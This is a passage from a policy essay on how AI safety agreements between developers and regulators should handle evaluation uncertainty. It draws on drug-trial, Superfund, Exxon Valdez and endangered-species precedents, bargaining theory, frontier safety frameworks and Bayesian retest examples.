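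Researchers also disagree about how much of the REDUCE-IT result came from the drug. The placebo was mineral oil, and some critics suspect it harmed the patients who took it, which would make Vascepa look better. According to *Cardiovascular, electrophysiologic, and hematologic effects of omega-3 fatty acids beyond reducing hypertriglyceridemia*, median LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, rose by 10.2% in the placebo group and 3.1% in the Vascepa group. The oil may have stopped patients from fully absorbing their statins. Fierce Pharma's *Will mineral-oil placebo torpedo Vascepa's game-changing CV label?* reports that the FDA investigated this possibility and could neither rule it out nor estimate the size of the effect.

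The FDA still thought the main result would hold. Healio's *FDA panel unanimously supports CV event risk reduction indication for icosapent ethyl* (2019) quotes an agency statistician who told the advisory panel that overturning the trial's conclusion would take a 20% increase. At the same meeting, Amarin conceded that it could not definitively exclude an effect of the mineral oil, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee votes unanimously in favor*. *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* adds that signs of inflammation also rose in the placebo group, but only slightly. Defenders of the result cite JELIS, an earlier Japanese trial that found a benefit without using mineral oil, and *A Practical Approach to the Management of Residual Cardiovascular Risk* makes the same argument. Vascepa most likely prevents some cardiovascular events, though possibly fewer than REDUCE-IT suggests.

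The 2013 panel had already found that the placebo made ANCHOR hard to interpret, according to a report on an NEJM blog, but REDUCE-IT was well under way by then and continued with the same oil as its placebo. So the trial that was supposed to resolve the doubt about ANCHOR shared a weakness that the panel had seen in ANCHOR. An AI agreement that names a future evaluation to settle a disputed premise could have the same problem, unless the parties can correct the evaluation after signing.

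### Superfund settlements

The law behind Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, makes those responsible pay. A company that settles usually wants a *covenant not to sue*, a promise that the government will bring no further claims about the site. Section 9622(f)(6) of title 42 of the U.S. Code limits that promise because nobody can be certain what lies under an old chemical dump.

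Under the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on these covenants (EPA 1987), a covenant about future liability generally must not cover liability from unknown conditions. It also does not take effect until the agency certifies that the cleanup is complete. If the agency later finds drums that were already buried when the company signed but that nobody knew about, it can require the company to deal with them. There are exceptions, including one for parties that contributed very little waste.

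Settlements often go further than the statute requires by also letting the government reopen them when it receives new information. A company that has settled may therefore have to pay again because scientists have revised their assessment of waste that was already known. The law firm Goldberg Segalla's *Reopener Alert* warns that companies face this risk and that newly recognised chemicals are increasing it.

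The rule is harsh but has a sound basis, since otherwise taxpayers or neighbours would pay for a company's pollution. However, it also gives companies less reason to settle. If the government can demand more money at any time, without limit, a company may prefer to fight the original claim.

### The Exxon Valdez reopener

Exxon negotiated a much narrower clause after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly eleven million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. In 1991 it settled the federal and state governments' civil claims for $900 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report by the United States and the State of Alaska* (2015) describes intense bargaining over a "Reopener for Unknown Injury". Exxon argued that its payment was large enough to cover unknown damage. The governments wanted the clause as insurance, though they did not expect to need it.

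The clause let the governments ask for up to $100 million more, but only between 1 September 2002 and 1 September 2006. They had to prove that the spill had caused a substantial loss or decline in a population, habitat or species, and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated that harm in 1991. They also had to give Exxon a detailed restoration plan 90 days before demanding payment, and show that the plan's costs were not grossly disproportionate to its benefits. The governments could spend the money only on restoration, so Exxon would owe nothing for harm animals had suffered in the meantime.

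In 2001, government scientists surveying the beaches found oil beneath the surface that was still toxic. It was breaking down by at most 4% a year, far more slowly than expected. Sea otters and harlequin ducks fed in the same places, and the oil seemed to be slowing their recovery. The governments sent Exxon a plan in May 2006. On 31 August, the day before the deadline, they demanded $92,240,982 (Alaska Department of Law, 2006).

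Exxon did not pay. The plan began with studies of where the oil was and how to remove it. Exxon declined to fund these, so the governments used money left over from the original settlement. The work took longer than they expected. In 2011 a judge declined to order Exxon to pay, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Won't Order Additional Damages Against Exxon for Valdez Spill* (2011) reported. By 2014 the studies showed that both species had recovered. The remaining oil could no longer count as a substantial loss, so the governments withdrew their demand in October 2015.

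This was only partly a failure, since the recovery was real and the governments still had over $200 million from the original settlement to spend on the beaches. But the clause favoured Exxon, because the company owed nothing for past harm and every year that the animals spent recovering weakened the case against it. Female ducks in oiled areas had been less likely to survive the winter until at least 1998, but the difference disappeared between 2000 and 2003, around the time the governments could first make a claim. If the governments had sued in 2006, they would have had better evidence of continuing harm, but they did not yet know which cleanup methods worked.

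The deadline could also have shut out a valid claim. In 2015, researchers reported that the oil had probably been more toxic to young herring than scientists had thought, which might explain why the local herring fishery had collapsed. The governments said this did not affect their decision, because removing the remaining oil would not help the herring. Even if it would have, the period for new claims had ended nine years earlier.

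### No surprises for landowners

The Endangered Species Act generally forbids landowners to harm protected animals, even by accident while logging or building. A landowner can get a permit for accidental harm by agreeing to a habitat conservation plan, which might set aside some of the land or pay to protect habitat elsewhere. These plans can last for decades. According to California Planning & Development Report, landowners wondered why they should go to this expense if the government could rewrite the permit at any time.

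The government responded with a policy in 1994, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service made a regulation in their *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances ("No Surprises") Rule* (1998). If unforeseen circumstances show that a species covered by a habitat conservation plan needs more protection, the government cannot demand more land or money from a permit holder who is properly carrying out the plan. The wildlife agency must prove that such circumstances exist. It may then ask for adjustments within the existing plan, but it must pay for anything more or persuade the permit holder to agree.

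The rule differs for *changed circumstances*, which are developments the parties can reasonably anticipate, such as a fire in a fire-prone area. The landowner must carry out any response the plan specifies, at its own expense, but again owes nothing extra if the plan does not cover the change. The agency therefore has a strong reason to insist on detailed provisions before it issues the permit.

Biologists and environmental groups objected that nature is unpredictable and that the rule makes endangered species bear the consequences. According to a court opinion published by the Environmental Law Reporter, the assurances apply even if the plan becomes inadequate to conserve the species. A fifty-year plan could easily become inadequate, because biologists may know little about a rare animal when they write the plan.

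Supporters reply that without assurances many landowners would make no plan, and the species would get less protection from the start. When the rule came out, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1998) also announced a policy to improve monitoring and *adaptive management* (adjusting conservation measures as results come in). As a last resort, the government kept the power to revoke a permit if continuing the activity would threaten the species' survival and nobody has fixed the problem. A court struck down the revocation rule because officials had not consulted the public properly, but they adopted it again from January 2005 (Federal Register, 2004).

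I find no way to say from these arguments alone which side is right, because the answer depends on money.

The supporters' argument holds only if wildlife agencies have the money to act when a landowner no longer has to. If an agency can prove that a species needs more habitat but cannot afford to buy any, it can only ask for help or consider revoking the permit.

The wildlife rule is useful for AI because it treats a foreseen problem as a reason to write down the response. In contract and treaty law, a party that foresaw a problem usually finds it harder to escape the deal. A plan modeled on the wildlife rule would have specified what Anthropic had to do if somebody found the universal bypass of Fable 5 that it had predicted, so Anthropic would have known the extent of its obligations in advance.

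### The rules compared

| | Trigger | Burden of proof | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial agreements | A substantial scientific issue identified after testing begins | FDA must give reasons; the company can appeal within the agency | None | The agreement ends, and the company may need a new trial; Amarin waited six years |
| Superfund settlements | Conditions unknown when the agency certified the cleanup; often also new information | The government | None in the statute | The company may have to pay for more cleanup, with no general ceiling |
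| Exxon Valdez reopener | A substantial loss that nobody could reasonably have anticipated | The governments | September 2002 to September 2006 | Up to $100 million; the governments asked for about $92 million and collected nothing |
| No Surprises rule | Unforeseen circumstances | The wildlife agency | Protection lasts as long as the permit | No new land or money from the landowner; the government pays or the species goes without |

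Suppose the company in the invented case agrees to run its filter, and the authority later discovers that the filter is too weak. A rule like Superfund's would require the company to build a better one at its own expense. A clause like Exxon's would require it to contribute up to a fixed sum, if the authority asked in time and could prove its case. A rule like No Surprises would require the authority to pay for the improvement unless the agreement had covered that possibility.

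Rules like these would do little for an AI developer whose model turned out to be harmless. A Superfund reopener only lets the government ask for more, and Exxon could not have gotten back part of its $900 million if the wildlife had recovered sooner. A landowner whose protected species turns out to be thriving can ask to amend the permit, but has no right to an amendment. A drug company needs the FDA's written consent to change an agreed trial. The drafters were mainly worried about deals that protected the public too little, so a developer that wants relief if its model was classified as too risky would have to negotiate its own clause.

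### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI models change much faster than drugs or beaches. Amarin's drug was the same substance in 2018 as in 2009, so the REDUCE-IT result still applied to the product on sale. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a new version within three months and replaced that one less than three months later. A clause like Exxon's, which the governments could not use for the first eleven years, would be useless for a model that its developer might retire within two years.

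Regulators also have far less evidence about AI from repeated trials. Before rescinding the ANCHOR agreement, the FDA had results from three large trials, and the two niacin trials alone had over 29,000 patients. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices was too small to settle its main question. However, testers can run an AI model thousands of times in a week. This helps answer questions such as whether the model can break into a practice network, but helps much less in judging whether it would make real attacks more common.

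The FDA and Exxon cases were also more public than the Fable 5 case. The FDA held its 2013 panel meeting in public and told Amarin which trials it was relying on. The Exxon studies appeared on a public website, so anyone could check whether the otters had recovered. The US government has never published its technical case against Fable 5, and its process for measuring cyber capabilities is classified. If officials could reopen an AI agreement because of a "substantial scientific issue" and keep that issue secret, the developer would have little more protection than under Lutnick's letter.

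Finally, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on computers it controlled, and a drug company can stop selling a drug. If the classification was too low, reopening the agreement could change what the developer releases next or make it pay for the damage, but it could not restore the safeguards on the downloaded copies. The authority could not buy those copies back either, whereas a wildlife agency can buy land. A ceiling like Exxon's would also limit the developer's payment to a sum chosen before anyone knew how much harm the model could do.

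## Renegotiation and bargaining power

The Exxon settlement and the wildlife permits fixed in advance what each side would owe if the science changed. Few AI agreements do this, so a developer that wants to change its commitments usually has to bargain. The result depends on both the new evidence and what each side would lose if the talks failed.

### Why parties renegotiate without a right to

Two parties can change almost any agreement if both prefer the new terms. Suppose the company in the invented case has promised to run its filter for three years, and after six months both sides accept that the filter protects nobody. The authority has no duty to release the company, but it would like earlier access to the next model, which the company can easily provide. It therefore releases the company from the promise in exchange for that access. The authority can ask for this access because the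 company would have to keep running the filter if the talks failed.

Both sides can anticipate renegotiation when they sign. A developer may promise more than it means to deliver if it expects to negotiate a release from its commitments later. A regulator that expects the developer to ask for relief may demand extra safeguards at the start so that it can concede some of them later.

### The hold-up problem

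*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, analyses how this expectation affects investment. In their model, a buyer and a seller spend money preparing for a trade, then learn what the trade is worth, and can then revise their contract. The contract cannot cover every situation, partly because a court cannot verify some facts that both parties can see. AI evaluations produce many such facts. For example, the company's engineers and the authority's testers may both know that the practice networks were too easy, but a judge would struggle to tell.

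Suppose the company can spend $6 million on a monitoring system built to the authority's specifications and useless for anything else. Releasing the model with the system in place would earn $10 million. The agreement allows release once the safeguards are "satisfactory", which nobody has defined. After the company has built the system, the authority asks for more. The $6 million is already spent, so the company would accept any further demand costing less than $10 million rather than not release the model. If the two sides settle halfway, the company makes concessions costing $5 million, keeps $5 million, and loses $1 million overall. A company that foresees this won't build the system, even though release would have earned $4 million more than the system cost.

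This is the *hold-up problem*. If the agreement had capped further demands at $3 million, the company would have built the system and made a $1 million profit.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole later showed that carefully designed contracts can often avoid the problem, even when the parties cannot describe future events in detail. Economists disagree about how well such contracts work when the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. They are harder to use with a public authority, because it generally cannot sign away its powers.

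Developers can also exploit investments that authorities have already made. The UK AI Security Institute has built up expert staff to test models, but no British statute lets it demand access to those models. If a developer threatened to withhold its next model unless the institute softened a report, the institute would have to weigh keeping the report as written against its ability to do future testing.

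### The ratchet effect

Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after it beat the last one, so managers learned to produce less than they could. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Suppose the company has promised a filter that blocks 90% of attack requests in an agreed test, and its engineers find a cheap way to block 97%. If the company reports this, the authority may write 97% into the next agreement, which will cover a new model that may be harder to protect. The company might prefer to report 91% and leave the improvement unused.

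A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find dangerous abilities that a less thorough rival would miss, and may face stricter terms as a result, which can discourage testing. Anthropic had a similar incentive under the old version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one of its justifications for rewriting the policy.

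The ratchet is weaker if one developer's good performance raises the standard for everyone. In the EU Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. A developer that publishes a better filter may therefore raise its rivals' costs as well as its own, which gives it some reason to publish. An authority could also promise to leave a standard unchanged for a fixed period whatever the developer reports, but the public might then get a weaker safeguard than the developer could provide.

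### How each side uses evaluations

A developer gains from finding evidence that would loosen its terms and from not looking for evidence that would tighten them. It can present a biased selection of evidence without falsifying anything. Suppose a model is above a threshold, but a test wrongly clears it one time in five. If the developer runs five such tests independently, there is about a 67% chance that at least one clears the model. The developer can then report that result and leave out the others.

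Outsiders might not notice if a developer tests less thoroughly. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers take positions on what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so a regulator will struggle to tell which developer has tested less thoroughly.

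Developers do not always act on these incentives. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. But Anthropic says it could implement those safeguards at reasonable cost, and the incentive to avoid unwelcome evidence is much stronger when the evidence could stop a release.

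A developer can partly remedy this by writing down beforehand what would change its mind. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that when it accepts a model's risks, it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If those conditions are specific, a regulator can ask whether anyone has checked them. But OpenAI writes the conditions itself and could choose ones that are unlikely to arise.

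Authorities have their own reasons to avoid unwelcome evidence. Officials who restricted a model because of a faulty test would face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, and other developers would trust their next test less. Repeated testing also works in their favour, because an authority that keeps looking for ways round a safeguard will probably find one eventually and can report that success without saying how many attempts failed.

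A regulator can also use an error to demand unrelated concessions. If a developer discovers that it put its model in too low a risk category, the regulator can reasonably ask for a better filter. But it might also ask for free computing power for its own research, knowing that the developer has little power to refuse.

American law limits this kind of bargaining in land-use cases. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the owners of a beachfront house wanted a permit to replace it with a larger one. The commission demanded that they let the public walk across their beach, although its concern was that the new house would block the view from the road. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it did not serve the purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. The rule protects property owners and would probably not help an AI developer facing export controls.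 However, the parties could agree to use the same test, so that any new demand has to address the error that reopened the talks.

By that test, some of Anthropic's June commitments, such as providing staff and computing power for joint research, look unrelated to the Amazon bypass. Anthropic may still have offered them willingly rather than under government pressure, since it presented the package partly as a continuation of earlier work.

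### Bargaining during a shutdown

In most economic models of bargaining, the side that loses less from delay gets better terms. A company whose product is off the market loses money every day, while the officials who ordered the shutdown lose very little directly. Suppose the shutdown costs the company $1 million a day and it expects to need twenty days to prove the order was a mistake. It would do better to accept any demand costing less than $20 million to end the shutdown immediately, even if it were certain of winning.

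When a company signs a commitment during a shutdown, its signature is poor evidence that it accepts the technical premise. Anthropic promised to block the technique in Amazon's report while maintaining that the technique was harmless. These positions are consistent because a company can make a commitment without believing in it.

The government also came under pressure in June, because defenders had lost access to Mythos 5 and dozens of security executives had publicly objected. It relieved some of this pressure by restoring Mythos 5 to selected institutions first, while Fable 5 stayed off the market. Restoring access only in part helps a developer, but it can also make the authority more willing to wait.

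An American court can release a party from a contract for duress if an improper threat left that party with no reasonable alternative. But a threat to use a legal power in good faith usually does not count as improper, and the June letters were not contracts.

Anthropic still had some choice. It could have sued, or kept the models off the market while it argued. It designed the new classifier itself, and it might well have agreed to two of the main commitments, reporting malicious activity and cooperating on protocols, even without a shutdown. An authority that wanted more meaningful consent could ask the developer to confirm or challenge each term once its model was back on sale. The developer would still know that the authority could restrict the model again, but it would no longer be losing money while it decided.

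A shutdown also affects developers that weren't part of it. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. If a notification can lead to another shutdown, Anthropic's staff have a reason to judge borderline cases insignificant, and other developers have a reason not to make the same promise.

### Anthropic rewrites its own policy

A developer does not need to renegotiate a commitment that nobody else can enforce, because it can publish a new version. Anthropic did this on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had presented the old policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they were not ready. The new version dropped that language.

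Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. This left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models on its own. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the future safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

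The ambiguity explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others, but it is a weak reason for dropping the pledge, because the company had already responded to it by applying safeguards as a precaution. The cost of the later safeguards is a much better reason. A company that expects to break a promise should probably say so before the promise is due.

Anthropic's defenders add that the old pledge was never absolute. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was recklessly heading for catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes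 that readers could easily think the company was binding itself "to the mast".

Critics reply that Anthropic benefited from this impression and did not correct it. According to GovAI, some also argue that the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. GovAI's analysts were less worried, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expect the change to make the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have been costly for the company. Governments would not react the same way to a report in which the company admits a high risk while justifying the release.

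Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under Version 3.0, it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

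The timing of Anthropic's revision makes it hard to tell whether the company was acting on what it had learned or on what was convenient. Its earlier threshold for automated research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Earlier in February, the company had conceded that this ability was becoming harder to rule out. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. That is the honest time to restructure it, but it is also when a company would most want to escape an expensive commitment.

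Anthropic dropped its pause pledge without negotiating with anyone, so no one could ask for anything in exchange. GovAI suggests some commitments that Anthropic could easily have added, including minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. A regulator might have insisted on both before giving up the pledge. Anthropic did add regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap, but it decided for itself whether these made up for the loss of the pledge.

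A developer cannot change its legal duties by revising its own policy. Anthropic addresses those duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy did not release it from any statute.

### Marginal-risk clauses

A *marginal-risk clause* lets a developer relax its safeguards when comparable models with weaker safeguards are already available. In effect, it permits the developer in advance to change its own commitment. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly.

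OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, applies if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its requirements, but only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified Astra on 1 September.

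Meta uses the comparison earlier, when it classifies the model. In its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's model is not critical and there may be no safeguard to relax. OpenAI's approach is easier for outsiders to follow because the company first has to admit that its model is dangerous.

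The argument for these clauses is that an expensive filter on one model protects very few people if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. Developers also worry about losing customers to a less careful competitor, although none of the frameworks lists this as a reason.

Williams and colleagues think developers will often get the comparison wrong. To use such a clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is above the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Developers struggle to establish whether even their own models are above the threshold, and rivals may keep some safeguards secret.

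The last step also requires that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The authors doubt that all three conditions usually hold. For accidents, such as a model giving harmful medical advice, the argument is weaker still, because the number of people harmed grows with the number of users. A second unsafe model therefore adds harm even if it is no worse than the first.

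Small relaxations can also add up. If ten developers each raise the total risk by 5%, an amount each might call negligible, the total rises by about 63%. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival slows this but does not prevent it, since the next developer can compare itself with OpenAI.

Anthropic used the same kind of reasoning in June when it argued that the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its case was stronger than most because it had run the tasks on other models that were available to anyone. A developer that relied on a competitor's press release would have much weaker evidence.

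### How the AI Office reads these clauses

According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 of the EU Code appears to permit such comparisons with openly available models for security, meaning protection against theft and unauthorised access. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download. They found it less clear whether a developer may use the comparison to weaken safeguards against misuse or accidents. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had been a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the ambiguity probably doesn't come just from a careless reading.

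One of the opening principles in the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* favours a strict answer. A signatory can generally use a simpler method than the state of the art only if that method conclusively rules out systemic risk. A competitor's weak filter does not rule out any risk. But the principle guides how signatories apply the Code and does not mention competitors.

The AI Office said on 17 July 2026 that developers should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). It said this at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies that signed it. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports the same position in a second account, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic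 risks and copyright transparency*.

The German trade publication Digital Magazin (2026) says that the AI Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August and attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure. According to the magazine, a developer would have to document which competing model it was using for comparison, and the office could reject the evidence. The magazine also says the office had not decided how to judge whether a rival's model was less safe. Neither of CADE's accounts includes these details, so they may be the magazine's interpretation.

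None of these accounts defines "exceptional". Developers release comparable models every few months, so the word would mean little if an ordinary competing release counted as exceptional. The AI Office's position is not law, but the office enforces the AI Act and can ask a signatory to justify its safeguards.

The AI Office was discussing developers that change their approach in response to a competitor's conduct, so its position may not cover a developer that is correcting its own mistake. The company in the invented case, for example, might have classified its model as dangerous because it believed that no other model could break into ordinary networks, and then learned that three models already on sale could. The company would still need the office to accept the distinction, and asking before switching off the filter would be safer than defending the decision afterwards.

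## How evaluation uncertainty should affect an agreement's durability

When a new test contradicts the one a commitment was based on, the parties often can't tell which is right, but they must still decide whether to keep the safeguard. Some people would keep it until someone formally changes the agreement, while others would let it lapse. Still others would make safeguards easier to add than to remove, or put a review date on every commitment.

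### The invented case with numbers

Suppose experts believe, before testing, there is a 20% chance that the model in the invented case can break into ordinary, defended networks. Their test flags 80% of the models that have this ability (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of the models that lack it (its *specificity*).

Among 1,000 such models, the test would flag 160 of the 200 dangerous ones and, wrongly, 80 of the 800 harmless ones. If it flags the company's model, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore 160 in 240, or about 67%. If the company ran an independent retest on all 240 flagged models, it would clear 32 dangerous ones and 72 harmless ones, so a negative result lowers the chance to 32 in 104, or about 31%. A second independent negative result lowers it to 9%.

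Suppose also that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm without the filter and none with it, and that the filter costs 10 in the same units. The filter is then worth its cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%.

| Test results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm without the filter | Is the filter worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 | Yes |
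| Positive | 67% | 67 | Yes |
| Positive, negative | 31% | 31 | Yes |
| Positive, negative, negative | 9% | 9 | No |
| Negative | 5% | 5 | No |
| Negative, positive | 31% | 31 | Yes |

After one negative retest, the model is probably harmless, but the expected harm is still three times the cost of the filter. If the company only had to show that the premise was more likely false than true, which is the usual standard in civil lawsuits, it could remove the filter too early.

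The first row of the table applies if somebody finds a fault in the original test that makes its positive result worthless. The chance then returns to 20%, and the filter is still worth its cost. Discrediting the test doesn't show that the model is harmless, but the company now needs only one sound negative test instead of two, since one would lower the chance to 5%.

Whether to keep the filter also depends heavily on the starting estimates. If the experts had started at 25%, the chance after two negative retests would be about 12% and the filter would stay. If the filter prevented only a quarter of the harm, it would be worth keeping only when the chance was above 40%, so it would be removed after the first retest. A regulator and a developer can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about the filter. They should agree on these estimates when they sign, before either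 knows the retest results.

### Keep the commitment until someone changes it

American courts apply this rule to their own orders. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), civil rights marchers had defied an injunction whose breadth and vagueness raised constitutional questions. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they should have asked the state courts to modify or dissolve it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1972) took the same view of sellers who had advertised bogus discounts in violation of a consent decree. The sellers had to obey the terms they had agreed to until the court changed them.

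The best argument for the rule is that the party paying for a safeguard should not decide whether it is still necessary. At 31%, the company could sincerely believe its model was harmless, and probably be correct, but it would still be wrong to switch off the filter.

Anthropic followed this rule in June when it complied with the Commerce Department's order while disputing the evidence. According to IT Brief UK, it also said it supported a statutory process for blocking unsafe models if the process was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. So Anthropic objected more to how the government had used its power than to the government having it.

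The main objection is that an authority may take months to act, because the burden of the filter falls on the company and its users and the authority has little reason to hurry. After the second negative retest, they would be bearing a burden of 10 to avoid an expected harm of 9. Defenders of the rule can reply that a deadline solves this problem without letting the company judge its own case, but that works only where an agreement has one. The June letters, for example, set no deadline for reconsidering the government's evidence.

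### Let the commitment lapse when the premise fails

The U.S. Supreme Court gave some support to this rule in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). Congress had imposed rent controls on Washington as an emergency measure and then extended them, declaring that the emergency still existed. The Court held that a law that depends on an emergency or other facts may stop operating when those facts change.

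The argument in AI is that an authority may restrict a model because it is dangerous, so the justification ends when the danger does. There is also a technical argument for letting the evidence expire. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which examines fairness audits of AI models that organisations access through a provider, points out that rules are usually general but audit evidence always comes from a specific system. If the provider changes the model, the rule still applies, but the evidence no longer covers the model in use.

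Critics of automatic lapse ask who decides that the premise has failed. In the example, the chance of danger falls from 67% to 31% and then to 9%, with no clear point at which the premise becomes false. The company would probably declare that the premise had failed once the chance reached 31%, while a cautious official might still have doubts at 9%.

The parties can answer this by agreeing beforehand on what counts as failure, such as two independent negative retests, and on who certifies the results. Even in *Chastleton*, the justices sent the case back for a lower court to establish the facts rather than leaving the decision to the landlords. With these additions, a lapse rule differs from the previous one mainly in who has to act. The company no longer needs the authority's permission to switch off the filter, so an authority that wants to keep it has to intervene.

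### Make tightening easy and loosening hard

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) comes close to this position. It argues that a company should strengthen its safeguards if it cannot persuasively show that a system's risk is low enough, even if the only problem is low confidence in the evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, which is a reason for caution. Another reason is that, in the example, missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as running an unnecessary filter.

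If no test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer may never be able to show that the model is safe enough to remove a safeguard. The safeguard would keep hindering users, including security staff whose work it blocks. Developers would also have a reason to test less, because only bad results would change what the agreement requires.

A defender of this position can reply that the parties should require low risk rather than certainty, and build their caution into the threshold. The example does this by requiring the filter at a 10% chance of danger. The test is also better at confirming the ability than at excluding it. A positive result multiplies the odds (the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is harmless) by 8, while a negative result divides them by only 4.5. So one positive retest is enough to impose the filter on a model that the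 first test cleared, but removing it from a model that the first test flagged takes two negative retests.

This asymmetry is enough for a safeguard that the company can easily restore. If the authority demanded a third negative retest merely to be careful, it would be double-counting the caution already built into the asymmetry.

### Make every commitment provisional

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends *adaptive governance*, an approach borrowed from climate and environmental policy in which rules are adjusted as evidence comes in. It argues that policymakers should actively look for up-to-date information because AI systems can change abruptly. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, makes a related argument, which Mowshowitz summarises as saying that developers know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely. If the company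 and the authority followed this advice, they might agree to the filter for six months and then review the evidence.

Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that a company cannot learn which firm commitments work by making some and dropping them, because commitments it would drop were never firm. He still thinks Anthropic was right to drop its old policy. Mowshowitz adds that the broken promise made it harder for governments and AI companies to trust each other.

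This objection is much weaker if the agreement contains the review date from the start, because then nobody has relied on a longer promise. Mowshowitz himself writes that a company should say so if its commitment depends on what others do.

A review date is useful in case nobody thinks to ask for a review, but the parties also need a way to start one earlier, because evidence does not arrive on schedule. Otherwise, the company might finish its second retest a week after the review and have to run a useless filter for another six months. The parties also have to decide what happens if they reach the date without agreeing. The company gains by stalling if the filter requirement expires then, while the authority gains by stalling if the requirement continues.

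### Retests that share a flaw

The second negative retest lowered the chance of danger to 9% only because it was independent of the first. Suppose the company reuses the same practice networks and prompts, so that half the time the second retest repeats the first one's result. A dangerous model that had passed the first retest would then pass the second 60% of the time instead of 20%. The chance of danger would fall only from 31% to 22%, so the filter should stay. Even a 4% chance of repetition would justify keeping it.

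A shared flaw can hurt the developer too. If the authority keeps testing the model on networks that are too easy, it will keep getting positive results. A second independent positive would raise the chance from 67% to 94%, but one with the same 50% chance of repeating the first result would raise it to only 77%.

Research on AI models that grade other models' answers shows how large this effect can be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine such judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The calculation uses this formula:

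n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

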